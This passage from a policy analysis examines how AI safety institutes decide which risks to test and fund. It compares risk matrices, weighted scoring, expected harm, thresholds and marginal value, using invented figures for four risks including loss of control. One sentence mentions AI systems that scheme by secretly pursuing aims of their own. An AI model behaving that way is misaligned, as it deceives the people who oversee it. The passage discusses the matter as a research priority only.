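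Another advantage of a publicly funded institute is its independence. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the companies that built the most advanced models ran most evaluations of them internally in 2023, and outsiders could not verify the results. A company has an interest in a favourable result. Thurnherr and colleagues point out that private testers who depend on AI companies for their income have a similar but weaker conflict of interest. A publicly funded institute can run the same test on several companies' models and choose which risks to test for. It can also pass warnings between companies when competition law and commercial secrecy may prevent them from doing so themselves. But an institute that relies on voluntary access has its own reason to stay on good terms with the companies, which limits its independence.

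Institutes can also brief ministers directly. On 29 November 2026 the British institute's directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). They wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day.

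The letter was only one influence on the prime minister, Andy Burnham, who says in the transcript *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) that his intervention also came from talks with AI companies and other leaders. Still, a university researcher with the same findings could hardly have expected a prime minister to read them out a day later.

At the same hearing, Burnham said that more AI-assisted cyberattacks had been reported to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. The centre already collects reports from public bodies and companies, so the AI Security Institute would gain little by building a second reporting system. The institute can do more good by testing which models make these attacks easier.

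### What other bodies do better

Companies know their own models best, and only they can change how a closed model behaves. Thurnherr and colleagues think it is cost-effective for companies to develop their own tests, especially when the work needs deep expertise and full access to a model. An institute can reasonably leave routine checks of each new version to the company and keep its own staff for testing the most dangerous abilities.

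Two of the nine criteria that Thurnherr and colleagues propose can conflict. When a harm may happen soon and no good test for it exists, they want whoever can build one fastest to do so, which may well be an AI company. But the more important it is to prevent a harm, the more they want the test's developer to have no stake in a reassuring result. The company could build a rough test in two weeks, and the institute could then check or replace it over the following months.

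Sector regulators and police have powers that an institute lacks. During a wave of AI-written investment scams, for instance, a financial regulator might order banks to delay suspicious payments while police trace accounts and arrest suspects. Both also hear from victims. An institute might spend three weeks measuring whether a new model makes the scams more convincing, give the results to the regulator and the police, and then move on to another risk.

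Universities are better suited than institutes to slow research, because model launches don't interrupt their work. A psychologist can follow 2,000 teenagers for five years to see how chatbots affect them. Several universities can also repeat an experiment and publish their disagreements. An institute can pay for such work through grants, but it then has less control over the quality.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said in 2023 that the British institute would focus on research that others in academia or industry cannot do or are not doing. Few others can ever do research that needs classified data, so the institute can keep that work for years. But research that others merely neglect may attract a dozen university groups by next year, and the institute should then consider leaving it to them. In its current agenda, the institute considers only whether a government-backed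 organisation is best placed to deliver the solutions.

Institutes should also let others decide how much risk is acceptable. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) concludes that this decision must rest with the government, which answers to Parliament. An institute can report that a model doubles a novice's chance of making a toxin, but ministers have to decide whether the country will tolerate that. Institutes always have some influence over the decision, because ministers will rarely debate a risk that nobody has measured.

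### Three criteria for working together

An institute can also leave a risk, or part of the work on it, to an institute in another country. Before the International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in November 2024, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, proposed three criteria for choosing what its members should do together:

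- *Urgency and potential impact*: how much the topic matters for AI safety and for government action, particularly in the near term.
- *Alignment with institutes' competencies*: whether the topic needs the technical, safety-focused skills that set institutes apart from other parts of government.
- *Elevated by collaboration*: whether several institutes working together would achieve more than the sum of their separate efforts.

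An institute can use the severity, likelihood and resilience criteria in the Network's joint statement to decide how much a risk matters, and the criteria from Adan and colleagues to decide who should do the work. A topic can score well on one set and badly on the other. For example, testing whether a model could help with a biological weapon is urgent and suits institutes' skills, but governments may refuse to share the most sensitive methods outside existing intelligence partnerships, so collaboration across all ten members adds little. Testing whether a model's safeguards work in many languages may be less urgent, but collaboration adds a great deal, because an institute in Kenya can find people to judge answers in Swahili more easily than one in London can.

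Adan and colleagues thought that standards, information sharing and evaluations met all three criteria particularly well. These are kinds of work rather than risk domains, so choosing them didn't settle whether the members should start with cyber misuse or fraud. They also worried that ten members with different interests would do only the little they could all agree on. To avoid that, they suggested working groups, which members would ideally join according to their expertise and comparative advantage.

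### How countries have divided the work

Cooperation began with agreements between pairs of governments. In April 2024 the United States signed one with Britain and opened a dialogue with the EU's AI Office on developing evaluation tools, while Britain set up partnerships with Canada and France, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) by CSIS, a Washington think tank. CSIS thought it was too early to assign each member of the Network a fixed responsibility, because most of the institutes were only months old. It suggested that the more mature institutes, such as those of the United States, Britain and Singapore, could do more of the work while countries such as Kenya and Australia contributed in more specialised ways.

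The members then ran three joint testing exercises, in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. The February exercise examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, and six other members took part, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The same three countries led the July exercise, on AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks using software tools. According to the department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), the July exercise covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity.

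Members did divide some of the work in July. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). But the exercises were meant to improve shared methods, as the AI Security Institute explains, not to let one country leave a risk such as fraud to another. The United States is not on the institute's list of participants for July.

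By 2026 some members had begun to specialise in questions of method. In one series, Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole applications, Canada's about what evaluators should disclose, and France's about priorities when resources are short. The safety unit of the EU's AI Office also contributed, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*. Specialising in method suits small institutes because a few people can write useful guidance without access to unreleased models. None of these arrangements makes one country responsible for a risk domain on behalf of the rest.

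One likely reason is that governments don't want to depend on each other for their security. In February 2026 NIST said that the American centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network's discussions. A government might accept another country's advice on how to write a test but still want its own people to run it on the models its hospitals and power stations use.

The Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained* argued that the EU's AI Office might do better to focus on enforcing the AI Act and leave risk assessment to a new scientific body. The think tank pointed out that the office still had no head of its safety unit more than 100 days after the office's launch in 2024. That evidence is now out of date, since the office has run joint tests. The stronger part of the argument is that companies may be less open with testers whose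 colleagues can fine them. But a regulator without its own testers would struggle to tell when a company's safety claims were wrong.

### When is a second test worth the money?

Institutes save money by dividing risks among themselves, but they lose a second check on each risk. Suppose a test misses a dangerous ability 20% of the time. If two institutes test the model independently, both will miss the ability only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2).

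The second institute could instead have tested for a danger that nobody had examined. That test would have cut the chance of missing the danger from 100% to 20%, or by 80 percentage points. If the two dangers are equally likely to be present and equally harmful, the first test of the neglected danger is worth five times as much as the second test of the familiar one. Repeating a test makes sense mainly when the familiar danger is at least five times as harmful as the neglected one, as a weapon capable of causing an epidemic could be.

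Two tests are less useful as checks on each other if they share software. Several national institutes already use Inspect, the British institute's free software for running evaluations. If half of all misses came from a fault in shared software that affected both institutes, they would both miss the ability about 11% of the time, not 4%, and the danger would have to be about nine times as costly to justify the second test. Institutes that want an independent second opinion should write some of their own tasks and use different methods for drawing out a model's abilities.

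Sharing results can save effort without giving up the check, but Adan and colleagues warn that companies may be less willing to let an institute test their models if they know it will pass the results to nine other governments. A country that relies wholly on a partner's findings will also be left with none if the partner stops sharing them. Governments have good reason to pay for some duplication on the gravest risks, but much less reason to run ten separate studies of minor questions, such as whether a model's refusals in French are polite.

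### The pull of existing expertise

Institutes often have a practical reason to favour the risks their staff already understand. A team of virologists can start testing a model's advice on viruses the day it gets access, whereas an institute without virologists may need a year to recruit them. Thurnherr and colleagues include expertise among their criteria for who should develop a test. But they add that public and private bodies can build expertise over time if they have enough resources, so an institute that lacks it today may still be able to take on the risk later.

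Suppose an existing team would avert £2 million of harm a year, starting now. A new team in a neglected domain would cost the same, avert nothing in its first year while the institute recruited, and then avert £3 million a year. After two years, the existing team would have averted £4 million of harm and the new team £3 million. Their totals would be equal after three years, and after five the new team would have averted £12 million and the existing team £10 million. A manager who has to show results within a one- or two-year budget will choose the existing team, even if the institute will last a decade.

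The early choices then reinforce themselves. If an institute's first recruits are computer security researchers, they will probably build good tests of hacking. Those tests produce clear results, which ministers notice, and the next budget pays for more security researchers. The institute can end up neglecting job losses or chatbot dependence because no one on staff knows how to measure them, even if nobody decided that they matter less.

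Mayne argues in *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality* that, in the wider field, poor evaluations can exaggerate a risk and draw resources to it, and that any rebalancing is slow. He doubts that demonstrations of scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues aims of its own, would bring more money to research on AI's effects on society.

The British institute's stated reasons for its early priorities included the potential for harm, the wish not to duplicate other people's work, and government expertise, for example in national security. Governments also employ epidemiologists, labour economists and child protection officers, so an argument from expertise could have supported quite different teams. An institute's first recruits can influence its direction, but they don't fix it. The British institute widened its work in its first year, when its societal impacts team took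 up criminal misuse and social destabilisation.

Horizon scanning, a systematic search for early signs of new risks, is one way to check for this bias. It works best if outsiders do much of it, because specialists tend to find risks in their own field, such as hacking. In 2023, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology suggested two useful sources: an international panel of experts from several disciplines, and a channel through which academics and the public could report harms. An institute could also compare its teams with a broad outside list of risks, such as the one in the Delphi study. It need not start a team for every gap, but somebody should have to explain why each gap exists.

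A more direct remedy is to hire people with skills the staff lacks. A manager with ten vacancies could reserve two for such people, or borrow an economist from a ministry for six months to find out whether a subject is worth a team. A small grant can serve the same purpose. When the institute does leave a risk to others, it could record which body is responsible and set a date to check whether that body has acted.

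Hiring this way also has drawbacks. Two economists without colleagues may achieve less than two more people on an established cyber team, and some subjects are neglected for good reason. A new team also needs time to learn which questions it can answer. A trial of about a year, with a decision at the end, is therefore safer than setting up a permanent team because of one worrying report.

### What should Britain's institute decline?

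In November, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) applied similar reasoning to the British institute in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. They consider the institute highly effective but too dependent on testing models before release, because companies can withdraw their cooperation and it now competes with other public bodies and American non-profits. They want it to work where it can add "unique value" and to avoid overstretching its technical staff. They think it should not become a research funder or lead the use of AI in public services.

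One of their proposals is for the institute to support Britain's AI assurance industry, the firms that check AI systems for customers and governments. The institute could develop Inspect into a common standard, which would lower costs for new firms. It could also help define what a firm must be able to do before it evaluates AI for critical infrastructure. The UK Accreditation Service, which approves testing and certification bodies, could then certify the firms that qualify. The government has estimated that the industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030 with the right support.

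If the institute helps the market for private testing grow, competent firms could take over routine tests and free its staff for work that needs classified knowledge. This is a better argument than the size of the market, which doesn't show how much harm the institute would prevent by helping it grow. However, many of those firms would depend on fees from the companies they assess. Certification by a separate body would help, but the institute would probably still have to repeat some of the firms' tests to check their quality.

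Cavanaugh and Camilleri also want the institute to do more research on neglected technical problems, including how to identify AI agents and trace their actions. They think the institute could be a neutral mediator because Britain is not one of the two AI superpowers. They suggest that it work with ARIA, Britain's agency for ambitious, high-risk research, and help set the priorities.

This fits their advice against becoming a research funder, if ARIA supplies most of the money. But the institute already gives grants, and stopping entirely would be a mistake. Funding a psychologist who studies teenagers and chatbots takes far less staff time than running the study in-house, and it lets the institute make sure that a risk it leaves to others gets some attention.

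"Unique value" is also a stricter test than comparative advantage. Several organisations can test a model for hacking skills, so the British institute's contribution there is not unique, but a second independent test may still be worth paying for when the danger is grave. Helping to build an industry could take engineers away from that testing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri accept that helping to build an industry would go beyond the institute's present remit as a security research body, and that ministers would have to widen it.

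## How can the criteria be combined into a budget?

An institute that has settled which risks belong to it still has to turn its criteria into sums of money. Risk analysts use several methods for this, including the likelihood-impact matrix, weighted scoring, expected harm, minimum thresholds and marginal value. No AI safety institute is known to divide its budget by any of them. An invented example shows how far apart their answers can be. Suppose an institute has £5 million to spend next year on four risks:

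| Risk | Likelihood | Total harm if it happens (units) | People reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological attack | 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 1 million |
| Hospital cyberattack | 0.2 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Mass fraud | 1 | 500 | 20 million |
| Loss of control | 0.00001 to 0.01 | 10,000,000 | 10 million |

Each likelihood is for one year. A unit is a fixed amount of harm. Converting deaths, injuries and financial losses into units is hard, but that has already been done. Experts' estimates for loss of control differ by a factor of 1,000. That range is wide but not absurd for an unprecedented event, given that Righetti's range for an engineered epidemic spans a factor of almost 90.

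### The likelihood-impact matrix

A likelihood-impact matrix is a grid with likelihood on one axis and impact on the other. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), the public version of an internal assessment, uses one for floods, pandemics, terrorist attacks and other emergencies. According to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), officials describe a reasonable worst case for each risk, meaning the worst version that is still plausible. They score its likelihood from 1 to 5, with boundaries at 0.2%, 1%, 5% and 25%, and its impact from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic). The impact score depends on the most severe consequences across seven dimensions, such as human welfare, essential services and the economy. A pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact.

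According to an older guide to the internal assessment, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published, officials wanted the grid to help them decide which risks needed their own plans. Risks in the red corner probably did, while officials could cover the others with more general plans for consequences that many emergencies share. That is a sensible use of a matrix, but it doesn't determine how much money each risk should get.

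To place the invented risks on the British grid, suppose an impact of 1 means under 1,000 units of harm, each further level is ten times higher, and 5 means a million units or more. The biological attack then scores 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact, the cyberattack 4 and 2, and fraud 5 and 1. Loss of control scores 5 for impact and 1 or 2 for likelihood, since its high estimate of 1% is at the top of the second band.

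Some organisations multiply the two scores. Here that gives the cyberattack 8 points and the biological attack 5, although the biological attack's expected harm is two and a half times as large (1,000 units against 400). Loss of control gets 5 points at the low estimate and 10 at the high one, although its expected harm is a thousand times as large at the high estimate.

Much of the trouble arises because the lowest likelihood band has no lower limit. A risk of 1 in 1,000 and a risk of 1 in 100,000 both score 1, and people discussing AI catastrophes argue most about likelihoods in this range. The time windows cause a smaller distortion. British officials estimate the likelihood of malicious risks over two years and of other risks over five, so a terrorist attack and a flood that each have a 5% likelihood get the same likelihood score, even though the attack is about two and a half times as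 likely in any one year.

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that such errors come from the method itself and not just from careless scoring. A typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, and it can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. When severe events are rarer than mild ones, the results can be worse than random.

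Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain how the reversal works. Take a grid with only two levels on each axis. A risk that is high on both counts as high, a risk that is low on both counts as low, and the mixed cells count as medium. Cox then supposed that frequency falls as severity rises:

frequency = z − severity

Suppose severity and frequency both run from 0 to 1, anything above 0.5 counts as high, and z is 0.75. A risk with a severity of 0.6 then has a frequency of 0.15, which puts it in a medium cell, and its size is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09. A risk with a severity of 0.4 has a frequency of 0.35, which puts it in the low cell, but its size is 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14. With these numbers, every risk in the low cell is larger than every risk in the medium cells, so choosing between them by colour is worse than choosing at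 random.

Vatanpour and colleagues looked for the same reversal in Canadian data on 12 infections that people can catch from donated blood. Frequency and severity were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81), as Cox's argument requires. Risks in the low-risk cells differed by a factor of 1,000, so the complaint about poor resolution held up. But the reversal appeared only when the researchers added invented infections that followed the same statistical trend. They concluded that matrices should inform decisions but not drive them, which seems right. The AI risks in the example follow the same pattern as the infections, since fraud is certain and mild while loss of control is rare and enormous.

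### A chart of urgency and consequences

A newer chart, in the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), replaces likelihood with urgency. The conference's AI safety and governance programme released the work in November. Qiao Qian (Renmin University of China), Zeng Yi (Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance) and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (University of Cambridge) led the programme's work. The writing group came from Renmin, the Beijing institute, the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences and the conference, and contributors included staff of Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei. The views are the writing group's own and do not bind any of these institutions.

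Urgency in the chart depends on how much harm is already happening, how fast it spreads and how long people have to intervene. Potential consequences depend on how far the harm reaches, how long it lasts and whether anyone can reverse it. Together they give four situations, each with its own response:

| | Localised, easily corrected | Widespread or hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| More urgent | Rapid response to contain the harm | Testing before release, and means to intervene afterwards |
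| Less urgent | Routine management and periodic review | Long-term monitoring and early adjustment |

The writers set no numerical thresholds and describe their judgements as qualitative. They also expect risks to change category over time. A danger seen only in controlled tests today may reach real systems once the capability spreads, and better safeguards may return a risk to routine management.

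The chart helps people choose a kind of response, which a likelihood-impact matrix does poorly. For instance, staff who class job losses as widespread but less urgent would track them across occupations and adjust training, rather than run a test in the week before a launch. But the chart is little help in dividing the £5 million. The biological attack and loss of control would probably share the top right cell, and the chart doesn't show how to split money between them. Loss of control belongs there only if the time left to intervene is short, which experts disagree about. Fraud is also hard to place, because each theft is small and local but together they affect 20 million people.

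The chart also has no axis for likelihood. The writers acknowledge that the likelihood of catastrophic risks is uncertain, so omitting it avoids false precision. But two equally severe dangers then look the same even if one is a thousand times as likely.

### Weighted scoring

With weighted scoring, analysts give each risk a score on every criterion, multiply each score by a weight, and add up the results:

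total score = (weight × score on scale) + (weight × score on likelihood) + (weight × score on reach)

The simplest way to score the risks is to rank them on each criterion. With four risks, the highest gets 4 points and the lowest gets 1. Loss of control ranks lowest on likelihood here, based on its low estimate.

| Risk | Scale | Likelihood | Reach | Total, equal weights | Total, scale counted twice |
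|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological attack | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Hospital cyberattack | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| Mass fraud | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 | 10 |
| Loss of control | 4 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 12 |

Fraud ranks first when all criteria have equal weights. If the institute doubles the weight on scale, loss of control ranks first with 12 points. Any weight on scale above one and a third is enough to put loss of control ahead of fraud. The top risk therefore depends on whether scale gets a weight of 1.2 or 1.5, and few people could say with confidence which is right.

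Ranks also lose most of the information about how much the risks differ. Loss of control would do 20,000 times as much harm as fraud, but it gets only three more points on scale. If the institute divided the £5 million in proportion to the equal-weight totals, each risk would get between £1 million and £1.5 million, which is close to not prioritising. Scoring both reach and scale also counts the same people twice.

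One advantage of this method is that people who could never agree on a unit of harm can often agree on a score from 1 to 5. Anyone can also see the weights and rerun the sum with different ones. The method can include criteria with no natural unit, such as whether a government body is best placed to act. Hammitt's *Improving Comparative Risk Analysis*, which is about environmental priorities in the United States, argues that the right method depends on the purpose. If officials want political agreement, the public and its representatives need to take part in the ranking, and strict consistency matters less. If they want to reduce as much risk as possible with a fixed budget, a more technical analysis is better.

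Hammitt also points out that a ranking reveals unstated trade-offs. Suppose people rank losing 100 million acres of wetland as worse than the extinction of a songbird, and the extinction as worse than losing 1 million acres. They have then valued the songbird at between 1 million and 100 million acres. Similarly, if an institute published its scores, an outsider could estimate how many fraud victims it treats as equivalent to one death.

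### Expected harm

Expected harm avoids arbitrary weights by multiplying likelihood by total harm:

- biological attack: 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 units a year;
- mass fraud: 1 × 500 = 500;
- hospital cyberattack: 0.2 × 2,000 = 400;
- loss of control: between 0.00001 × 10,000,000 = 100 and 0.01 × 10,000,000 = 100,000.

Loss of control therefore ranks last under the low estimate, at a quarter of the cyberattack's figure, and first under the high estimate, by a factor of 100. An analyst who considers both estimates equally likely should average them, which gives a likelihood of about 0.005 and an expected harm of 50,050 units. Almost all of that average comes from the high estimate. Some analysts would prefer the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, about 0.0003, which gives an expected harm of about 3,200 units. Loss of control ranks first with either method, by a factor of 50 with the ordinary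 average and about three with the logarithmic midpoint. The ordinary average is the right one for expected harm if the two estimates are equally likely. Whether they are is a matter of judgement, and a single expert's high estimate can dominate the result.

The ranking also depends on how the institute draws the boundaries between risks. If it splits fraud into voice cloning and fake investments, at 250 units each, both fall below the hospital cyberattack, although victims lose just as much money. Hammitt gives the example of air pollution, which might rank high as a single category, while some of the pollutants within it would rank high and others low. He sees no principled way to choose the categories. An institute makes such a choice, perhaps without noticing, when it gives "criminal misuse" one line in its budget and divides cyber misuse among three teams.

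A more serious objection is that the size of a risk does not show how much of it money can remove. Cox (2012), in *Evaluating and Improving Risk Formulas for Allocating Limited Budgets to Expensive Risk-Reduction*, tested simple formulas such as probability × impact in simulations deliberately designed to favour them. Budgets that followed the formulas achieved as little as 60% of the risk reduction that the best possible choices achieved for the same cost.

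### Minimum thresholds

Thresholds can keep a risk off the list, require action on it, or guarantee it some money. They are quick to apply and stop analysts from spending weeks on the details of a minor risk.

The older British guide that the Covid inquiry published sets thresholds for including a risk on the list. A risk generally needed at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring in the next year. For a deliberate attack, officials could instead rely on credible evidence that someone had the intent and ability to carry it out and that Britain was vulnerable. A risk was unlikely to qualify if it scored zero in several categories of impact or if its consequences resembled those of a more likely risk.

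The low estimate for the likelihood of loss of control is exactly 1 in 100,000, so it would just make the list. An estimate of 1 in 110,000 would drop it, although the expected harm would be almost the same. Such small numbers are also easy to get wrong. In one place, the guide itself gives 1 in 100,000 as 0.00001%, which is actually 1 in 10 million.

Officials also set risks aside for later review if there was too little evidence to assess them. That rule is reasonable for a list of emergencies that need plans, but it works poorly for an AI safety institute, because part of an institute's job is to produce the evidence. An institute that followed the rule would exclude the risks that most need a first study.

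Regulators in other industries use thresholds to mark how much risk is acceptable, and Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) give examples in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. An institute could likewise work first on any risk above a threshold. If the threshold for a catastrophe were 1 in 10,000 a year, the biological attack would exceed it. Loss of control would exceed it at the high estimate but fall well below it at the low one.

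Koessler and colleagues wrote mainly about companies deciding whether to release a model. They argue that setting risk thresholds in advance makes it harder for people to talk themselves into accepting a risk, and helps companies spend safety money consistently. But estimates of AI risk are still unreliable, and companies have an incentive to produce low ones, so they want thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. Teams inside an institute may have the opposite incentive, because a high estimate can help them keep their budget.

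A minimum can also apply to spending. The United States has given every state a minimum amount of some homeland security grants before distributing the rest, on the theory that terrorists could strike anywhere, according to sources quoted by Quadrifoglio (2021). One of those sources, de Rugy, objected that nobody had supported this approach with reasoned analysis. An institute that guarantees each risk domain a small team is doing something similar, and the example makes it possible to work out the cost of that guarantee once the effects of spending are known.

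### Marginal value

The marginal value of spending on a risk is the harm averted by the next unit of money. Suppose the first £1 million spent on each risk averts 0.1% of the expected harm from the biological attack, 2% from the cyberattack, 0.1% from fraud and 0.01% from loss of control, and that each further £1 million averts half as much as the one before because staff do the most useful work first. The table gives the units of harm averted by each successive £1 million.

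| Risk | 1st £1m | 2nd £1m | 3rd £1m | 4th £1m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological attack | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Hospital cyberattack | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Mass fraud | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.06 |
| Loss of control (low estimate) | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.0025 | 0.00125 |
| Loss of control (high estimate) | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |

For the cyberattack, the first figure is 2% of 400 units, or 8. The institute then spends £1 million at a time, always on the option with the largest remaining figure.

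At the low estimate for loss of control, the institute spends the first £3 million on the cyberattack, where each successive million averts 8, 4 and 2 units of harm. The next largest reduction is 1 unit, from either a fourth million on the cyberattack or a first million on the biological attack, so the institute funds both. The cyberattack gets £4 million and the biological attack gets £1 million, averting 16 units of harm in total.

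At the high estimate, the five largest numbers are 10, 8, 5, 4 and 2.5, which add up to 29.5 units averted. Loss of control gets £3 million and the cyberattack gets £2 million.

At the low estimate, most of the money goes to the cyberattack because it is the easiest risk to reduce, even though its expected harm is only the third largest. Putting all £5 million into the biological attack, the largest risk at that estimate, would avert fewer than 2 units. Dividing the money in proportion to expected harm would avert about 10 units, or roughly 64% of the best result. At the high estimate, proportional division would achieve about 66% of the best result.

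Guaranteeing £1 million to each risk also loses the institute about a sixth of the benefit under either estimate. At the low estimate, the remaining £1 million is best spent on the cyberattack risk, and the budget averts about 13.5 units instead of 16. At the high estimate, it averts 24.5 instead of 29.5. That loss might be worth accepting for some protection against wrong numbers, including the percentages above, but officials should know about it.

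Environmental agencies had a similar argument decades ago. Staff of the US Environmental Protection Agency compared the size of each risk the agency handled with the money and attention it received, and found that resources followed public opinion more than the agency's own experts' ranking. Officials then tried to spend more on the larger risks. Hammitt objects that ranking risks by size is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for using a limited budget well, and that agencies should rank the available actions by how much risk each removes for its cost. Ranking by size is a fair substitute only when the largest risks are also the cheapest to reduce, which tends to happen when protecting people from each risk costs about the same.

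In Cox's 2012 simulations, ranking risks by risk reduction per unit of cost achieved 98% to 100% of the best possible result, except with the smallest budgets, which could cover very few risks. A small institute may have such a budget. If useful work on loss of control needs at least £2 million for a team and computing power, a manager can't fund it £1 million at a time and should compare whole packages of projects instead.

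The main weakness of marginal value is that it depends on what share of the harm the spending would avert, which nobody knows. If the first £1 million spent on fraud averted 2% of the harm instead of 0.1%, it would avert 10 units and fraud would go to the top of the list. Medicine and accident prevention have decades of studies on how much harm spending averts, and Hammitt cites a review of more than 500 life-saving measures. AI safety institutes have nothing comparable and would have to guess. Even so, a rough written guess can be better than a precise measure of the wrong thing, because colleagues can argue with it and correct it later.

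### What is it worth to find out?

The £5 million plan depends heavily on whether the low or the high estimate for loss of control is right. The institute could pay for a study first. If the two estimates are equally likely, and a study would settle the matter completely, these steps show the most it should pay:

1. *Without the study*, the institute uses the average likelihood of about 0.005. The first £1 million spent on loss of control then averts about 5 units, the second 2.5 and the third 1.25. The best plan is £3 million for the cyberattack and £2 million for loss of control. It averts 14 units if the low estimate is right and 29 if the high one is, or 21.5 on average.
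2. *With the study*, the institute chooses the right plan each time and averts 16 or 29.5 units, or 22.75 on average.
3. *The gain* is about 1.24 units.
4. *The cost* comes out of the same £5 million. The last £1 million in the informed plans averts 1 unit at the low estimate and 2.5 at the high one, or 1.75 on average. If part of £1 million buys a proportional part of the benefit, the study breaks even at 1.24 ÷ 1.75, or about £0.7 million.

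Most of the gain comes from learning that the risk is small. In that case the institute avoids wasting £2 million on loss of control and averts nearly 2 more units. If the risk is large, it averts only half a unit more, because the cautious plan was already close to the best one. A study can therefore be worth funding because it might rule a danger out.

The £0.7 million is a maximum, because no real study could tell 1 in 100 from 1 in 100,000 with certainty, and one that only shifted the odds would be worth less. A study that could not change the plan would be worth nothing to this budget, which is why the French institute advises asking beforehand which results would change the next step.

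### Which of these methods do institutes use?

Little public information exists on how AI safety institutes combine these criteria into a budget. Staff of the AI Security Institute may use informal scoring, since most organisations do when they plan a budget, but nothing in its research agenda confirms this.

Other parts of the British government do use matrices, but AI has no entry of its own on the main one. The guide to the 2026 register treats the evolving impact of AI as a chronic risk, a long-term problem that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. The UK government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) assesses 26 such risks by a different method. AI affects the matrix indirectly, because officials must show how it worsens sudden emergencies such as cyberattacks. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology also keeps an AI risk register that includes loss-of-control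 scenarios, according to a government answer on Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* page. The institute belongs to that department, so its managers have probably seen the register, but whether it affects their budget is unknown.

GAO, the US Congress's auditor, examined federal agencies' assessments of AI risks to critical infrastructure. These agencies are not safety institutes, but they had instructions to assess AI risk. None of their assessments included a measure that reflected both the size of the harm and its probability. The Beijing institute's part in the urgency-and-consequences chart shows that some of its staff think in those terms, but not that it sets its budget that way.

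Minimum thresholds probably come closest to what institutes do in practice. Britain's requirement that a harm be severe and widespread, or threaten national security, works like a threshold without a number. So does the American focus on "demonstrable risks". Such rules determine which risks qualify for funding, and managers decide how much each one receives.

### When reports arrive faster than staff can read them

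Choosing between four risks once a year is easier than choosing between dozens of reports every month. Incident records are growing quickly. The World Internet Conference's report, using data from an OECD monitor, counts about 4,600 AI incidents and hazards in the media for 2025 and more than that for the first eight months of 2026. Part of the growth may come from changes in media coverage and in how the monitor collects reports. But a body that has to follow up these reports could easily receive more than it can handle.

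Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025), in *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*, built a simulation of that problem. Two of the three work at the European Commission's research centre, but they wrote in a personal capacity. Their imaginary supervisor receives an average of 25 reports a month from ordinary users, 12 from organised public efforts to find faults, and five from experts. It has enough capacity for about half the work. Each report has a cost, a potential damage, and an accessibility between 0 and 1, which measures how easily someone could run into the problem or exploit it. The priority of a report is

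priority = log(1 + accessibility × potential damage)

The logarithm keeps a few extreme reports from outweighing all the others. For example, a problem with an accessibility of 0.8 and a potential damage of 50 gets a priority of 3.7. One with an accessibility of 0.2 and a potential damage of 5,000 gets 6.9, less than twice as much.

Cebrian and colleagues compared four policies for a supervisor handling reports. The supervisor could take them in order of arrival, pick them at random, take the highest-priority reports first, or balance priority against coverage of different types of risk. They ran each policy 100 times over 15 simulated months, using the first three months to set the supervisor's capacity. The last column of the table divides average damage by average cost, which matters because the supervisor's capacity is fixed.

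| Policy | Average potential damage per report handled | Average cost per report | Damage addressed per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 181 | 8.6 | 21 |
| Random | 205 | 8.2 | 25 |
| Highest priority first | 559 | 11.2 | 50 |
| Priority balanced with diversity | 458 | 9.7 | 47 |

Ranking reports by priority addressed more than twice as much damage for the same effort as taking them in the order they arrived. The balanced policy addressed about 5% less damage per unit of effort than ranking by priority. If this held for a real supervisor, they could include some diversity as a precaution and lose little.

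Under both ranking policies, the supervisor handled a larger share of reports from experts and organised efforts, and a smaller share from ordinary users. In these runs, this spread attention more evenly across types of risk, because experts reported on subjects that users did not mention, such as security and long-term effects on society. The neglect appeared in a second model, in which members of a group report more when the supervisor handles a larger share of their reports than they expect, and less when it handles a smaller share. Over time, the experts' incentive to report rose and everyone else's fell. Security and alignment problems declined, but problems with content moderation and users' everyday experience returned.

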